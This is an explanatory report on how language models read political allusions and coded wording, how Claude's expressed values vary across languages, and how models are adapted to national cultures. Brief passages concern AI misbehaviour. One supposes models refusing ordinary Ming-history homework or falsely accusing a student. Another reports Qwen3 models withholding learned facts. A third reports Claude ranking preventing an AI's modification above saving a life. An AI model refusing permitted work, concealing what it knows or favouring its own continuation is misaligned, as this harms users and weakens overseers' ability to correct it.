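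Wu's intentions are still uncertain. He wrote articles about Hai Rui just before and after the Lushan conference, so Peng Dehuai's fall can't have inspired all of them. But Peng evidently accepted the comparison, because he wrote to Mao in 1962 that he wanted to be a Hai Rui. *Hai Jui dismissed from office*, a University of British Columbia thesis that translates the play into English, notes that nobody seemed certain how the play satirised Mao. If a user asks a model whether the play criticises Mao, a good answer would explain who read it that way and why, and add that Wu denied it.

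### Missing an allusion and inventing one

Someone who writes in Chinese, "We need more people like Hai Rui today," might only want honest accountants, or might be criticising a leader who punishes his critics. A model can miss the criticism or see criticism where none was intended.

| | The writer only admires honesty | The writer is criticising a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees no political meaning | Correct | Misses the criticism |
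| Model sees a political meaning | Invents a criticism | Correct |

If a model misses the political criticism in a historical allusion, it could translate every sentence of an essay accurately and still lose the essay's point. It might also mistake an ordinary historical reference for criticism, and refuse to help a student with homework on the Ming dynasty or tell a teacher that the student was attacking the government. Such an accusation can be dangerous, as it was for the historian Wu Han, who died in prison in 1969 after his play about a Ming official was denounced as a veiled attack on Mao.

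The 2025 national standard discourages needless refusals as well as prohibited content, so Chinese companies have reasons to avoid both. A keyword filter is little help because Hai Rui's name can appear in a school essay or a veiled protest.

For more than a decade, Chinese internet users have joked that Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, and censors have removed many of these comparisons. Unlike Hai Rui, the bear simply stands for Xi, with no story about rulers and officials behind it, so a company can easily add it to a list of sensitive terms.

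Alibaba's Qwen seems to treat Winnie the Pooh as a sensitive subject. In an October 2026 article about new research on the model, CBS News wrote that Qwen had "no tolerance" for the character. That description doesn't show how often Qwen reacts this way, or whether it responds to the joke comparing Xi Jinping to the bear or only to the name. One way to find out would be to ask Qwen to summarise A. A. Milne's original stories. Because they have nothing to do with Xi, a refusal would suggest that the model responds only to the name.

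### Allegories with and without a hint

*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) measured how often models miss a hidden historical meaning. For the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 270 short fantasy and science fiction stories, ten for each of 27 historical events. Each story had to represent its event and include some clues, but could not name the event or the people and places involved.

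One story set in a magical realm represents the Emergency in India from 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties after a court ruled against her election, and her son Sanjay promoted forced sterilisation and slum clearance. In the story, scholars declare that the realm's ruler has extended her reign illegitimately, and she responds with a decree that silences the realm. Her son, who holds no office, has spirits "soul-bound" by force and old districts torn down.

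Six models then interpreted the stories. One prompt asked what the model thought of the story and requested an in-depth analysis. Another told the model it was a Harvard historian and asked whether the author was alluding to a historical event. The table gives the percentage of stories for which each model identified the right event.

| Model | Asked for an analysis | Asked to look for history |
|---|---|---|
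| GPT-5 | 45 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 63 |

GPT-5-mini scored 5% without the hint but could identify most of the events when asked to look for one, so a lack of historical knowledge can't explain the low score. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written the stories, rarely mentioned the right event unless the prompt asked about history. A user who asks for a summary of an essay could therefore get one that misses an allusion the model can recognise.

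Including an author's name that suited the event in the prompt, such as an Indian name for the story about the Emergency, also raised GPT-5's score on the plain request from 45% to 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 45% to 51%. Telling the model that it was a reader with such a name had a similar effect on both models, but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 21% to 15%. Readers of Wu Han's play similarly used what they knew about him and about what had happened at Lushan.

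Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their stories are not subtle, so models would probably miss more allusions in real political writing. Every story contained an allusion, so the test can't measure how often a model would invent one in an ordinary fantasy story. Telling models to look for history might make that mistake more common. No people took the test for comparison. All six models were American, and none of the events came from China's domestic politics, though two were wars in which China fought.

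### Historical references in Persian posts

Real political writing in Persian provides better evidence. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 Persian Twitter posts from between 2013 and 2022. Three native speakers labelled 31% of them as hateful, using a definition that included hostility towards political groups. About three quarters of the hateful posts had political targets. The annotators also recorded whether the hostility was explicit or implied.

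One post says that certain people had better stop talking about religion now that they hug Chávez's mother. Its hostility depends on an allusion to 2013, when Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, embraced Hugo Chávez's mother at the Venezuelan leader's funeral and caused a religious controversy in Iran. The researchers trained two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, on other posts from the collection, and both classified this one as not hateful.

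The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the posts a model flags that really are hateful, and recall is the share of the hateful posts that it flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a collection contains 100 hateful posts and a model flags 50 posts, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.53, or 53 on a scale of 100. If it correctly flags one post and no others, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.01, so its F1 is 2 on the same scale.

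Llama 3 scored 84 on explicit hate but only 2 on hate expressed through cultural or historical references. It scored 4 on sarcasm and figurative language and 5 on other indirect hostility. Gemma 3's scores ranked the types in the same order.

The score of 2 probably depends on about 20 posts. Only 7% of the hateful posts were implicit, and 48% of those used cultural or historical references, which comes to about 100 posts in the whole collection. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing. Recognising one or two more posts would have raised the score noticeably, but the gap between 2 and 84 is far too large to be due to chance.

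The annotators also found these posts difficult, although each had lived in Iran for more than twenty years. They agreed less on cultural and historical references (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43) than on sarcasm (0.55), mainly because they didn't all recognise the same allusions. Many Iranians may therefore also read as harmless some of the posts that the models seemed to misjudge.

GPT-5, which had no training on the collection, was better at detecting implied hostility but also flagged it where there was none. Unlike the two trained models, it detected the mockery in a post about a man waving a key, the campaign symbol of former president Hassan Rouhani. But GPT-5 also labelled as hateful a joke that the Iran nuclear deal was so good that people were still looking for its results. The annotators considered this ordinary criticism. A platform that relied on GPT-5 to moderate such posts could delete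 legitimate political comments.

### Coded restaurant reviews

Coded wording hides a meaning in the form of the words, so a reader may not need to know any history to understand it. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) examines 7,744 Chinese-language reviews of American businesses on Google Maps, 900 of which contained coded wording. In Chinese, "not tasty" can sound like "newspaper eat" when said quickly. A Chinese speaker can therefore read the phrase as a warning, while a business owner who relies on machine translation sees nonsense.

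The reviews test whether models notice when a Chinese text's intended meaning differs from its literal one, although the reviews aren't political. After reading a definition and some examples, five models judged whether each review contained coded wording.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77 | 79 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 92 | 77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 | 80 | 74 |
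| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | 43 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 35 | 68 | 46 |

Gemini found nearly all the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged weren't coded. Qwen raised fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the coded ones. The models would probably detect less in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to look for hidden meanings.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem outside the test, because coded wording is rare. The researchers read a sample of 5,391 restaurant reviews in full and found it in only 19 (0.35%). If the test covered the whole collection, Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of the uncoded reviews. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 600 of 10,000 ordinary reviews while catching 32 of the 35 coded ones. The real number might be lower, because the researchers chose some of the uncoded reviews for their resemblance to coded ones. A system that looked for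 political allusions would have the same problem if most people who mention Hai Rui are simply discussing history.

Even the researchers sometimes suspected a code where there was none, as with one expression that turned out to be ordinary Beijing dialect. The most frequent coded expression in the collection was a playful spelling of a common Chinese particle. People use this spelling to sound cute, so a model that overlooks it misses very little of the meaning.

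Failing to understand coded words can still change how a model judges a review. Wan and colleagues had the models guess how many stars each reviewer had given and measured their mean squared error, which gives larger misses more weight. When the researchers replaced the coded words with their plain meaning, Qwen's error fell from 1.90 to 1.27 and GPT-5-mini's fell from 0.68 to 0.55. The change made almost no difference for Gemini or DeepSeek, so the coded words aren't always what makes these reviews hard to judge.

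### The missing test of Chinese models

None of these three studies tests allusions to classical Chinese texts or Chinese history. They also don't measure whether an allusion makes a model refuse a question or change its political answer. The tests of censorship in Chinese models mostly name the sensitive subject directly, so a model's refusal rate on questions about Tiananmen is weak evidence of how it would respond to a remark about a Ming emperor.

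An experiment could give a model three requests that mention Hai Rui: a school history exercise, an essay about why honest officials lose their jobs today, and a direct question about Mao's treatment of Peng Dehuai. If the model refused all three, it would probably be reacting to the name. If it refused only the essay and the question, it would seem to be using the context to recognise the political meaning. Repeating the exercise and essay with a Ming official who has no modern political associations would show whether the model was avoiding Hai Rui in particular.

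The researchers would also have to ask the model separately what the allusion means, since a bland reply to the essay could come from a model that missed the criticism or from one that recognised it and avoided the subject. Even then, they might not be able to tell which happened, because Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models can withhold facts they have learned.

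## Values in real use

Most tests of models' values use questions that researchers wrote. Records of real conversations show what people ask and how a model responds when nobody is testing it. But real users rarely send the same request in two languages, so a difference in the model's responses between languages is harder to interpret than in an experiment.

### What conversations show that tests miss

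Huang and colleagues studied the values Claude expressed in real conversations, because a questionnaire measures only the values its author thought to ask about. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on fact. They then used Claude models to identify the values in each answer, which produced a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, which are less prominent in value frameworks designed for people.

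Many of the other values depended on the task. Claude emphasised "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice, for example, and "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial historical events. It also tended to mirror its users, stressing authenticity to people who had stressed it themselves. It strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations.

Records can also show how common a problem is. The state-media researchers used them to estimate how few Chinese-language conversations begin with a political request, which a test consisting only of political questions can't measure.

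A model's behaviour is hard to compare across languages because the people who write in each language differ, and so do their tasks. Many Indians use English at work, so the conversations they have in Hindi may be more personal. Someone who writes in Chinese could live in Taipei, Singapore or Vancouver. Suppose Claude is warm in 80% of conversations about relationships and 20% of conversations about business, whatever the language. If half of the Hindi conversations and a fifth of the English ones are about relationships, and the rest are about business, Claude will be warm in 50% of the Hindi conversations and 32% of the English ones, even though it treats the same request identically in both languages.

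### Claude in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, tries to remove such differences. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample has about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

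The researchers merged the 3,307 values from the earlier study into 339 broader ones, and Claude marked each as present or absent in every conversation. Claude also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The researchers adjusted the results statistically for all three, in effect comparing similar requests from users who expressed similar values. In the invented example above, this adjustment would remove the gap between Hindi and English.

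To make 339 values manageable, the researchers looked for ones that tend to appear together. Answers that express encouragement also tend to be positive and are less likely to stress accuracy, so one scale can run from warmth to rigour. They kept four such scales, including one from candour (being open about uncertainty) to execution (producing a polished, confident result).

| Scale | Languages nearest each end | Models nearest each end |
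|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Arabic; English | Sonnet 4.6; Opus 4.7 |
| Warmth to rigour | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian | Sonnet 4.6; Opus 4.7 |
| Depth to brevity | English; Arabic | Opus 4.7; Sonnet 4.6 |
| Candour to execution | Dutch; Indonesian | Opus 4.7; Opus 4.6 |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic also says Claude emphasises different values in Chinese than in English, but Chinese isn't among the extremes on any of the four scales.

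Models differ less from each other than conversations with the same model do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart on the deference and caution scale. If conversations follow a normal distribution, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two models are almost as far apart on the depth and brevity scale. Languages varied least on these two scales and most on the other two, so a user who switches language may notice a different kind of change from one who switches model.

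None of the four scales measures political views, or whether advice favours the individual or the family. Claude could be much warmer in Hindi and still favour personal choice as strongly as Jeripity Venkata found. The results for Chinese also don't show how Claude describes the Chinese government.

### Limits of the language comparison

The four scales capture about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, so most of the differences between conversations lie outside them. Some of those differences, such as how much weight an answer gives to family duty, might vary more by language than warmth does. The 15% is not the share that language explains, which could be much smaller.

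Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, also assigned the value labels. It might, for example, mislabel the ordinary polite forms of Hindi as warmth. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out some remaining bias. This is a concern because Fu and Liu found that model graders often judge the same material differently in different languages.

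The adjustments may also remove too little, because two requests can both count as feedback on a business plan even though one comes from a student and the other from a consultant. Or they may remove too much. If Arabic speakers tend to write warmly and Claude replies warmly, adjusting for the users' values removes that part of the difference, even though Arabic speakers still receive warmer answers.

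Anthropic studied its own product, and it treats the match between its results and people's impressions of the models as a sign that the method works. Some of those impressions came from its own staff and one of its launch announcements, so they aren't an independent check. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis on the same data because the original conversations are private.

Anthropic (2026) has begun to let outside researchers study its usage data. In a pilot that spring, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed their own study of roughly 250,000 conversations. They saw only categories and percentages, and Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories without anyone noticing. The results released so far include no comparison between languages. The Oxford group found that Claude's warmth and users'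 positive feelings tended to appear together. Either could cause the other, so part of Claude's warmth in Hindi may come from the way Hindi users write.

### Whether the variation is desirable

Anthropic doesn't yet know why Claude's values differ between languages or how much of this variation is desirable. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages' data may contain more professional writing. Claude could also be following each language's conversational norms. Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't specify how its values should vary by language.

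Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is. If Claude lists the same faults in both languages but words them more gently in Hindi, this could be good manners. But if the Hindi answer leaves out a fault that would bankrupt the company, the Hindi speaker has received worse advice. Both Hindi answers could score as warm on a scale from warmth to rigour, so the scale can't reliably separate these cases. Researchers could tell them apart by giving Claude the same plan in both languages and counting the serious faults it mentions in each.

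### The writing task changes a model's choices

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of text a model is writing changes its preferences. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3, made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. They made each choice in five settings: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no task. They could reason in up to 768 tokens before choosing.

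In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. Comparing every pair of settings for each model and question gave 300 comparisons, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of them. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B alone was also 37%. Smaller changes had less effect on that model. Rewording the prompt produced a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5%.

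All five models leaned more towards richer countries, such as Switzerland and Japan, when they had no writing task, and more towards poorer ones when writing a video script. A prompt with no task is therefore a poor neutral baseline, although most tests of models' values use one. Across all settings combined, Mistral (French), Qwen (Chinese) and Claude (American) all favoured poorer countries on subjective questions, so the developer's country didn't determine whether a model favoured richer or poorer countries.

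The second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region, receiving a million dollars or stopping an AI from being shut down. The researchers used each model's choices to calculate a utility score, μ, for every outcome. A higher score means the model chose the outcome more often. The score for "no change" is fixed at 0. The exchange rate between outcomes A and B is |μ_A / μ_B|. If preventing a death scores 4 and receiving a million dollars scores 2, the rate is 2. If the money's score falls to 1 when the model is writing a Reddit post, the rate rises to 4.

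The order of the outcomes was very stable between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates were not stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. This measure exaggerates the typical change, because it compares the two extremes and even random variation would push it above 1. Averaged over all pairs of settings, the rates differed by a factor of 1.55. The largest shifts also mean little, because a rate can change greatly when the score it is divided by is close to 0.

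Some of the changes affected serious choices. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI from being modified above preventing one death when it wrote a school essay. It did so for two regions when it wrote a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

A model writing a Reddit post may be imitating what people write there rather than expressing its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences have changed or it is guessing what the user expects. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading the post. It matters more for the claim that a safety test in one setting predicts behaviour in another, though the results are a good reason to be cautious about that claim whatever the cause.

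The size of the effect outside forced choices is less certain. When nine models wrote freely on 100 topics in five contexts, their rankings on measures of emotion and personality changed with the context, but the differences between the models were tiny. All the prompts were in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether the writing task matters more or less than the language. But the results fit Vals AI's finding that naming a company's country or running a model inside coding software can change the model's political answers.

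### How AI suggestions change people's writing

A model's cultural leanings can also affect what its users write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants received suggestions from GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words at a time as they typed. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%.

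The average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. This doesn't show which group moved towards the other, so the researchers also compared texts when only one group had used AI. With AI, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Americans, while Americans' writing moved 0.12 closer to that of unaided Indians, so the Indians apparently moved further.

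In another test, a classifier predicted each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without AI to 83.5% with it. For the emails alone, which didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time in the AI group, so the classifier could barely distinguish the AI-assisted emails by country. Grammar corrections don't seem to explain the drop, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount for writers from both countries.

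Indians writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those writing with AI wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian writing without AI chose sushi, but three of the 36 writing with it did, which is too few to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choice.

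The similarity results are less certain than their very small p-values suggest. The statistical test treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although they came from only 118 people and each text appeared in many pairs. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) also warns that text length affects this kind of score. That is probably a smaller problem here, because Agarwal and colleagues report similar text lengths in all four groups.

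A later experiment extended this work to Japan, with complete drafts instead of short suggestions. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first unaided. For each of the other two, they were given an AI draft that they could edit or ignore. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and polite requests. The table shows how the number of polite or indirect expressions per 100 words changed from the unaided email.

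| Writers | With the direct draft | With the deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | -3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | -0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that AI has more influence when its style clashes with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that everyone ended up close to the style of the AI's draft, so those who had started furthest away moved the most. On average, more than 85% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft. Their statistical model also supports this explanation. For each additional polite expression in a person's unaided email, the AI-assisted email contained only about 0.07 more, so most of the differences between writers had disappeared. Some of that loss would appear anyway, because a single email is an unreliable measure of someone's style.

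The effect in ordinary use is probably smaller, since the researchers chose drafts that differed as much as possible. They also analysed only people who had requested both drafts, which left out 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Neither this experiment nor the Indian one tested whether people kept writing differently after they stopped using the AI.

The language of the prompt may protect some users. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more deferential drafts when Sakai and colleagues prompted them in Japanese rather than English, so a Japanese employee would normally start from a draft closer to local style. An Indian user who writes in English doesn't give the model that signal. In a preliminary check by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions only when the text already contained something Indian.

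## Adapting models to a country or culture

A company that wants a model's answers to suit a particular country can name the country in the prompt, train the model further on local text, train it on the preferences of people in many countries, or build its own model. These methods differ greatly in cost, and a method that changes how a model answers survey questions may barely change the advice it gives.

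### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open-weight models. They asked each model ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride, with and without the words "You are a citizen of [country]".

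They then placed each model's answers on a map that social scientists use to summarise the World Values Survey. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Cultural distance is the length of the straight line between the model's position and a country's. If a model is 1.2 units from Japan on one axis and 0.9 on the other, its distance is √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5. The table gives the average distance across countries.

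| Model | No country named | Country named | Instruction found by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

For the last column, software tried many instructions, kept the one that brought the answers closest to the survey results, and applied it to countries it hadn't used in the search. For four of the five models, this brought the answers closer to the survey results than only naming the country did.

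Some of the improvement is almost guaranteed, because a model that isn't given a country has a single position on the map, which can't be close to both Sweden and Jordan. The gains were largest for countries far from the models' usual answers. In a broader comparison that included countries used in the search, the software's instructions moved gpt-oss-120b 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States.

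Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, had less success with a different questionnaire, which measures six dimensions such as acceptance of hierarchy. They prompted eight models to adapt to each of six countries. Seven models moved closer to the countries overall, but Llama 3.1 moved further away from five of the six. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the countries fell from 1,037 to 792. Luther and Brown report this as a decrease of 30.87%, but they seem to have divided by the lower figure, and the correct decrease is 23.6%.

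When Luther and Brown prompted the models for France, all eight scored closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 209 points from the French scores and 60 from the American ones. Naming a Western country in the prompt may therefore only move a model's scores closer to American ones.

Eren and colleagues asked models to answer as a citizen, which is a different task from advising one. A model can imitate a Jordanian survey respondent well and still give a Jordanian user its usual advice. For example, Claude usually kept the same position when Pourdavood named a country in requests for advice.

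Researchers can also adjust a model's internal numbers while it answers. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, did this with three open models and four target cultures. Moving a model along one axis of the cultural map also shifted it along the other, so making its answers more traditional could also make them more or less supportive of autonomy.

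### Training on local text

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. Further training can add knowledge, as AI Singapore tried to do with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two versions built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models. The developers continued pretraining the smaller one on 150 billion tokens and the larger one on 33.5 billion. The text included instructions in regional languages, translations to and from English, and material on reasoning and code. In post-training, a much larger Nvidia model scored the new models' answers.

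On a test covering seven languages, where guessing would score 0, the larger model's overall score rose from 49.30 to 63.44. Its cultural score in Indonesian rose from 48.82 to 67.85. The smaller model's cultural score rose from 31.86 to 45.42 in Malay but fell from 10.16 to 3.27 in Tamil.

These scores measure cultural knowledge and, for Filipino, whether a model responds appropriately to everyday situations, but not whether its values resemble those of people in the region. Most of the cultural score comes from a test of relationships between cultural entities. *SEA-NLI* (2026) explains that the test started from Wikipedia and GPT-5.2 generated further material, so even a local test can depend on an American model.

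The gains also can't all be credited to local text, since the large Nvidia model may have contributed. More text may not help much in languages that the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits inefficiently. Nemotron's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did.

### Collecting preferences in many countries

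Post-training often relies on people choosing between several replies, but they can only choose from the replies a model generates. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the replies are secular, their choices can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, asked about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expression side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

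Zhang and colleagues' solution was to ask one model for four responses that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. They then tried to train Llama models towards particular values. Models trained on ordinary sets of responses beat the originals only about half the time, while those trained on the more varied sets won about 70% to 90% of the time.

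In this experiment, GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and judged the trained models. The result shows that varied responses make it possible to teach different values, but not that people in Brazil or India would prefer the trained models. Meta used the same approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree.

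Recruiting people in dozens of countries is expensive. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used existing surveys instead. They had language models turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 examples, each with a realistic request, a response that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries.

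The researchers tested each copy on 900 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward the best performers, and compared the copy's scores with those of managers in the country. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user was from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Naming a country therefore seems to work much better for survey answers than for advice, although the two experiments used different models and measures. Training on the Community Alignment dataset helped moderately for India but not for Brazil.

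Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. They judged the trained model's answer more typical of their country about 66% of the time. The researchers picked the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would be less obvious in ordinary use. The trained models remained much more alike than the countries are, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. Much of the improvement may therefore come from all the trained models shifting away from the original model's values in the same way.

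### Building a national model

Governments may want their own model even if it fits local values no better than a foreign one. Taiwan News reports one official's view that "sovereign AI" depends on both whether a model can reflect the country's perspective and whether its computers operate under domestic law.

Switzerland's Apertus is a fully open model family supported by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre (*Apertus*, 2025). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version is 13 points behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on tests of knowledge in English, but only two or three points behind on multilingual and cultural tests. The 70-billion-parameter version improved on its predecessor on all but one of the multilingual and cultural tests, though it still trails the strongest open-weight models. These results show that a public project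 can be competitive in many languages, but they don't show that Apertus has Swiss values.

Taiwan's TAIDE uses a cheaper method, adding local data to foreign models. It began with Meta's Llama 2. AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted* describes TAIDE's aim as incorporating Taiwanese "language, values, and customs". According to Taiwan News, the developers now combine models such as Google's Gemma with government documents and text in minority languages. One researcher called TAIDE a "bulwark" for Taiwan's autonomy.

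Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has also collected more than 1.2 billion tokens of training text, and both TAIDE's developers and Google have applied to use it. That is less than 1% of what SEA-LION's smaller model was trained on, so it could add facts about Taiwan but probably couldn't outweigh what a large model had already learned.

To find out whether the added data works, researchers would have to compare TAIDE with the model it was built on, using identical prompts. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) shows how much the prompt can affect a score. A single placeholder character in the system prompt moved one very large model from last place (58.2%) to first (83.9%), because the model copied the format of an example answer.

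Results from India suggest that a national model may not have local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones. Mistral 3.1 answered 81% of questions about Indian customs correctly, while Sarvam-M, which its Indian developers based on Mistral, answered 79% correctly. Only one of the four Indian models compared with their base models scored higher, at 53% against 50%. SEA-LION's larger model did much better after regional training, perhaps because it is newer and larger and started from low scores in several languages.

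When the prompt named no country, all the Indian models' answers to the ten survey questions about values were further from the average Indian's answers than the average American's were. For example, 53% of Indian respondents said military rule would be a very or somewhat good way to govern, while Sarvam-M, one of the Indian models, put 98% of its probability on "very bad".

The researchers argue that a model made for India fails even if it is neutral between Indian and American opinion. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because a model that matched Indian opinion on military rule would favour it about half the time.

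### Modified versions of Chinese models

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and several companies have released versions of Alibaba's Qwen that they say no longer follow the Chinese government's line. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that Interpretic AI's changes to Qwen3.8-27B cut the share of censored answers to Pan and Xu's sensitive questions, asked in Chinese, from 86.7% to 3.5%.

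Hirundo reports that the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0% in the modified model, based on its own test of 500 questions. The three gaps it had found in code security between clients were no longer statistically significant. But in another comparison, the modified model still wrote less secure code for an American defence contractor than for a neutral client.

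These figures come from the companies that promote the models, and they haven't been replicated. A low censorship score also doesn't mean the answers are true, and Interpretic itself warns that a substantive answer may be wrong.

Ozerov's study for Vals AI, which sells evaluations rather than modified models, provides a partial check. Some modified Qwen models leaned less towards China and endorsed official positions less often, but the original lean could still "creep out". The study appeared before Interpretic and Hirundo published their results, so it may not have covered the same versions. The lean seems reducible, but buyers should test a modified model on their own tasks and in every language they use.

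### What adaptation should aim for

The companies modifying Qwen want to remove one government's views, while TAIDE's developers want to add their own society's values. Whether either change improves a model depends on how the model should answer.

Some people want models to give the same answer in every language. Whether soldiers shot protesters doesn't depend on who is asking and, on this view, neither does a woman's right to work. A uniform answer is also easier to check, and it protects users whose government or family would prefer them to hear something else. But it has to be based on some set of values, and the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested already largely agree on values that many people in all five countries studied don't prefer.

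The main argument for fitting answers to local norms is that if the default reflects one culture, using it everywhere imposes that culture on everyone else. But local norms can conflict with people's rights. Eren and colleagues describe research by Zhou and colleagues in which models less aligned with Western populations gave more culturally varied answers but were also more likely to contradict human-rights principles. The PLURAL data reproduce survey respondents' views, even views that bribery is justified or that men have more right to a job than women.

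Others want a model to present several views with their sources and let the user decide. This gives users more information and makes it easier to check where a claim comes from. But someone still has to choose which views to include, and putting a false claim next to a true one can make the false one look respectable.

### A massacre that a government denies

Suppose soldiers killed several hundred villagers. Survivors, photographs and foreign reporters documented the killings, but the country's government denies they happened. A user asks about them in the country's main language.

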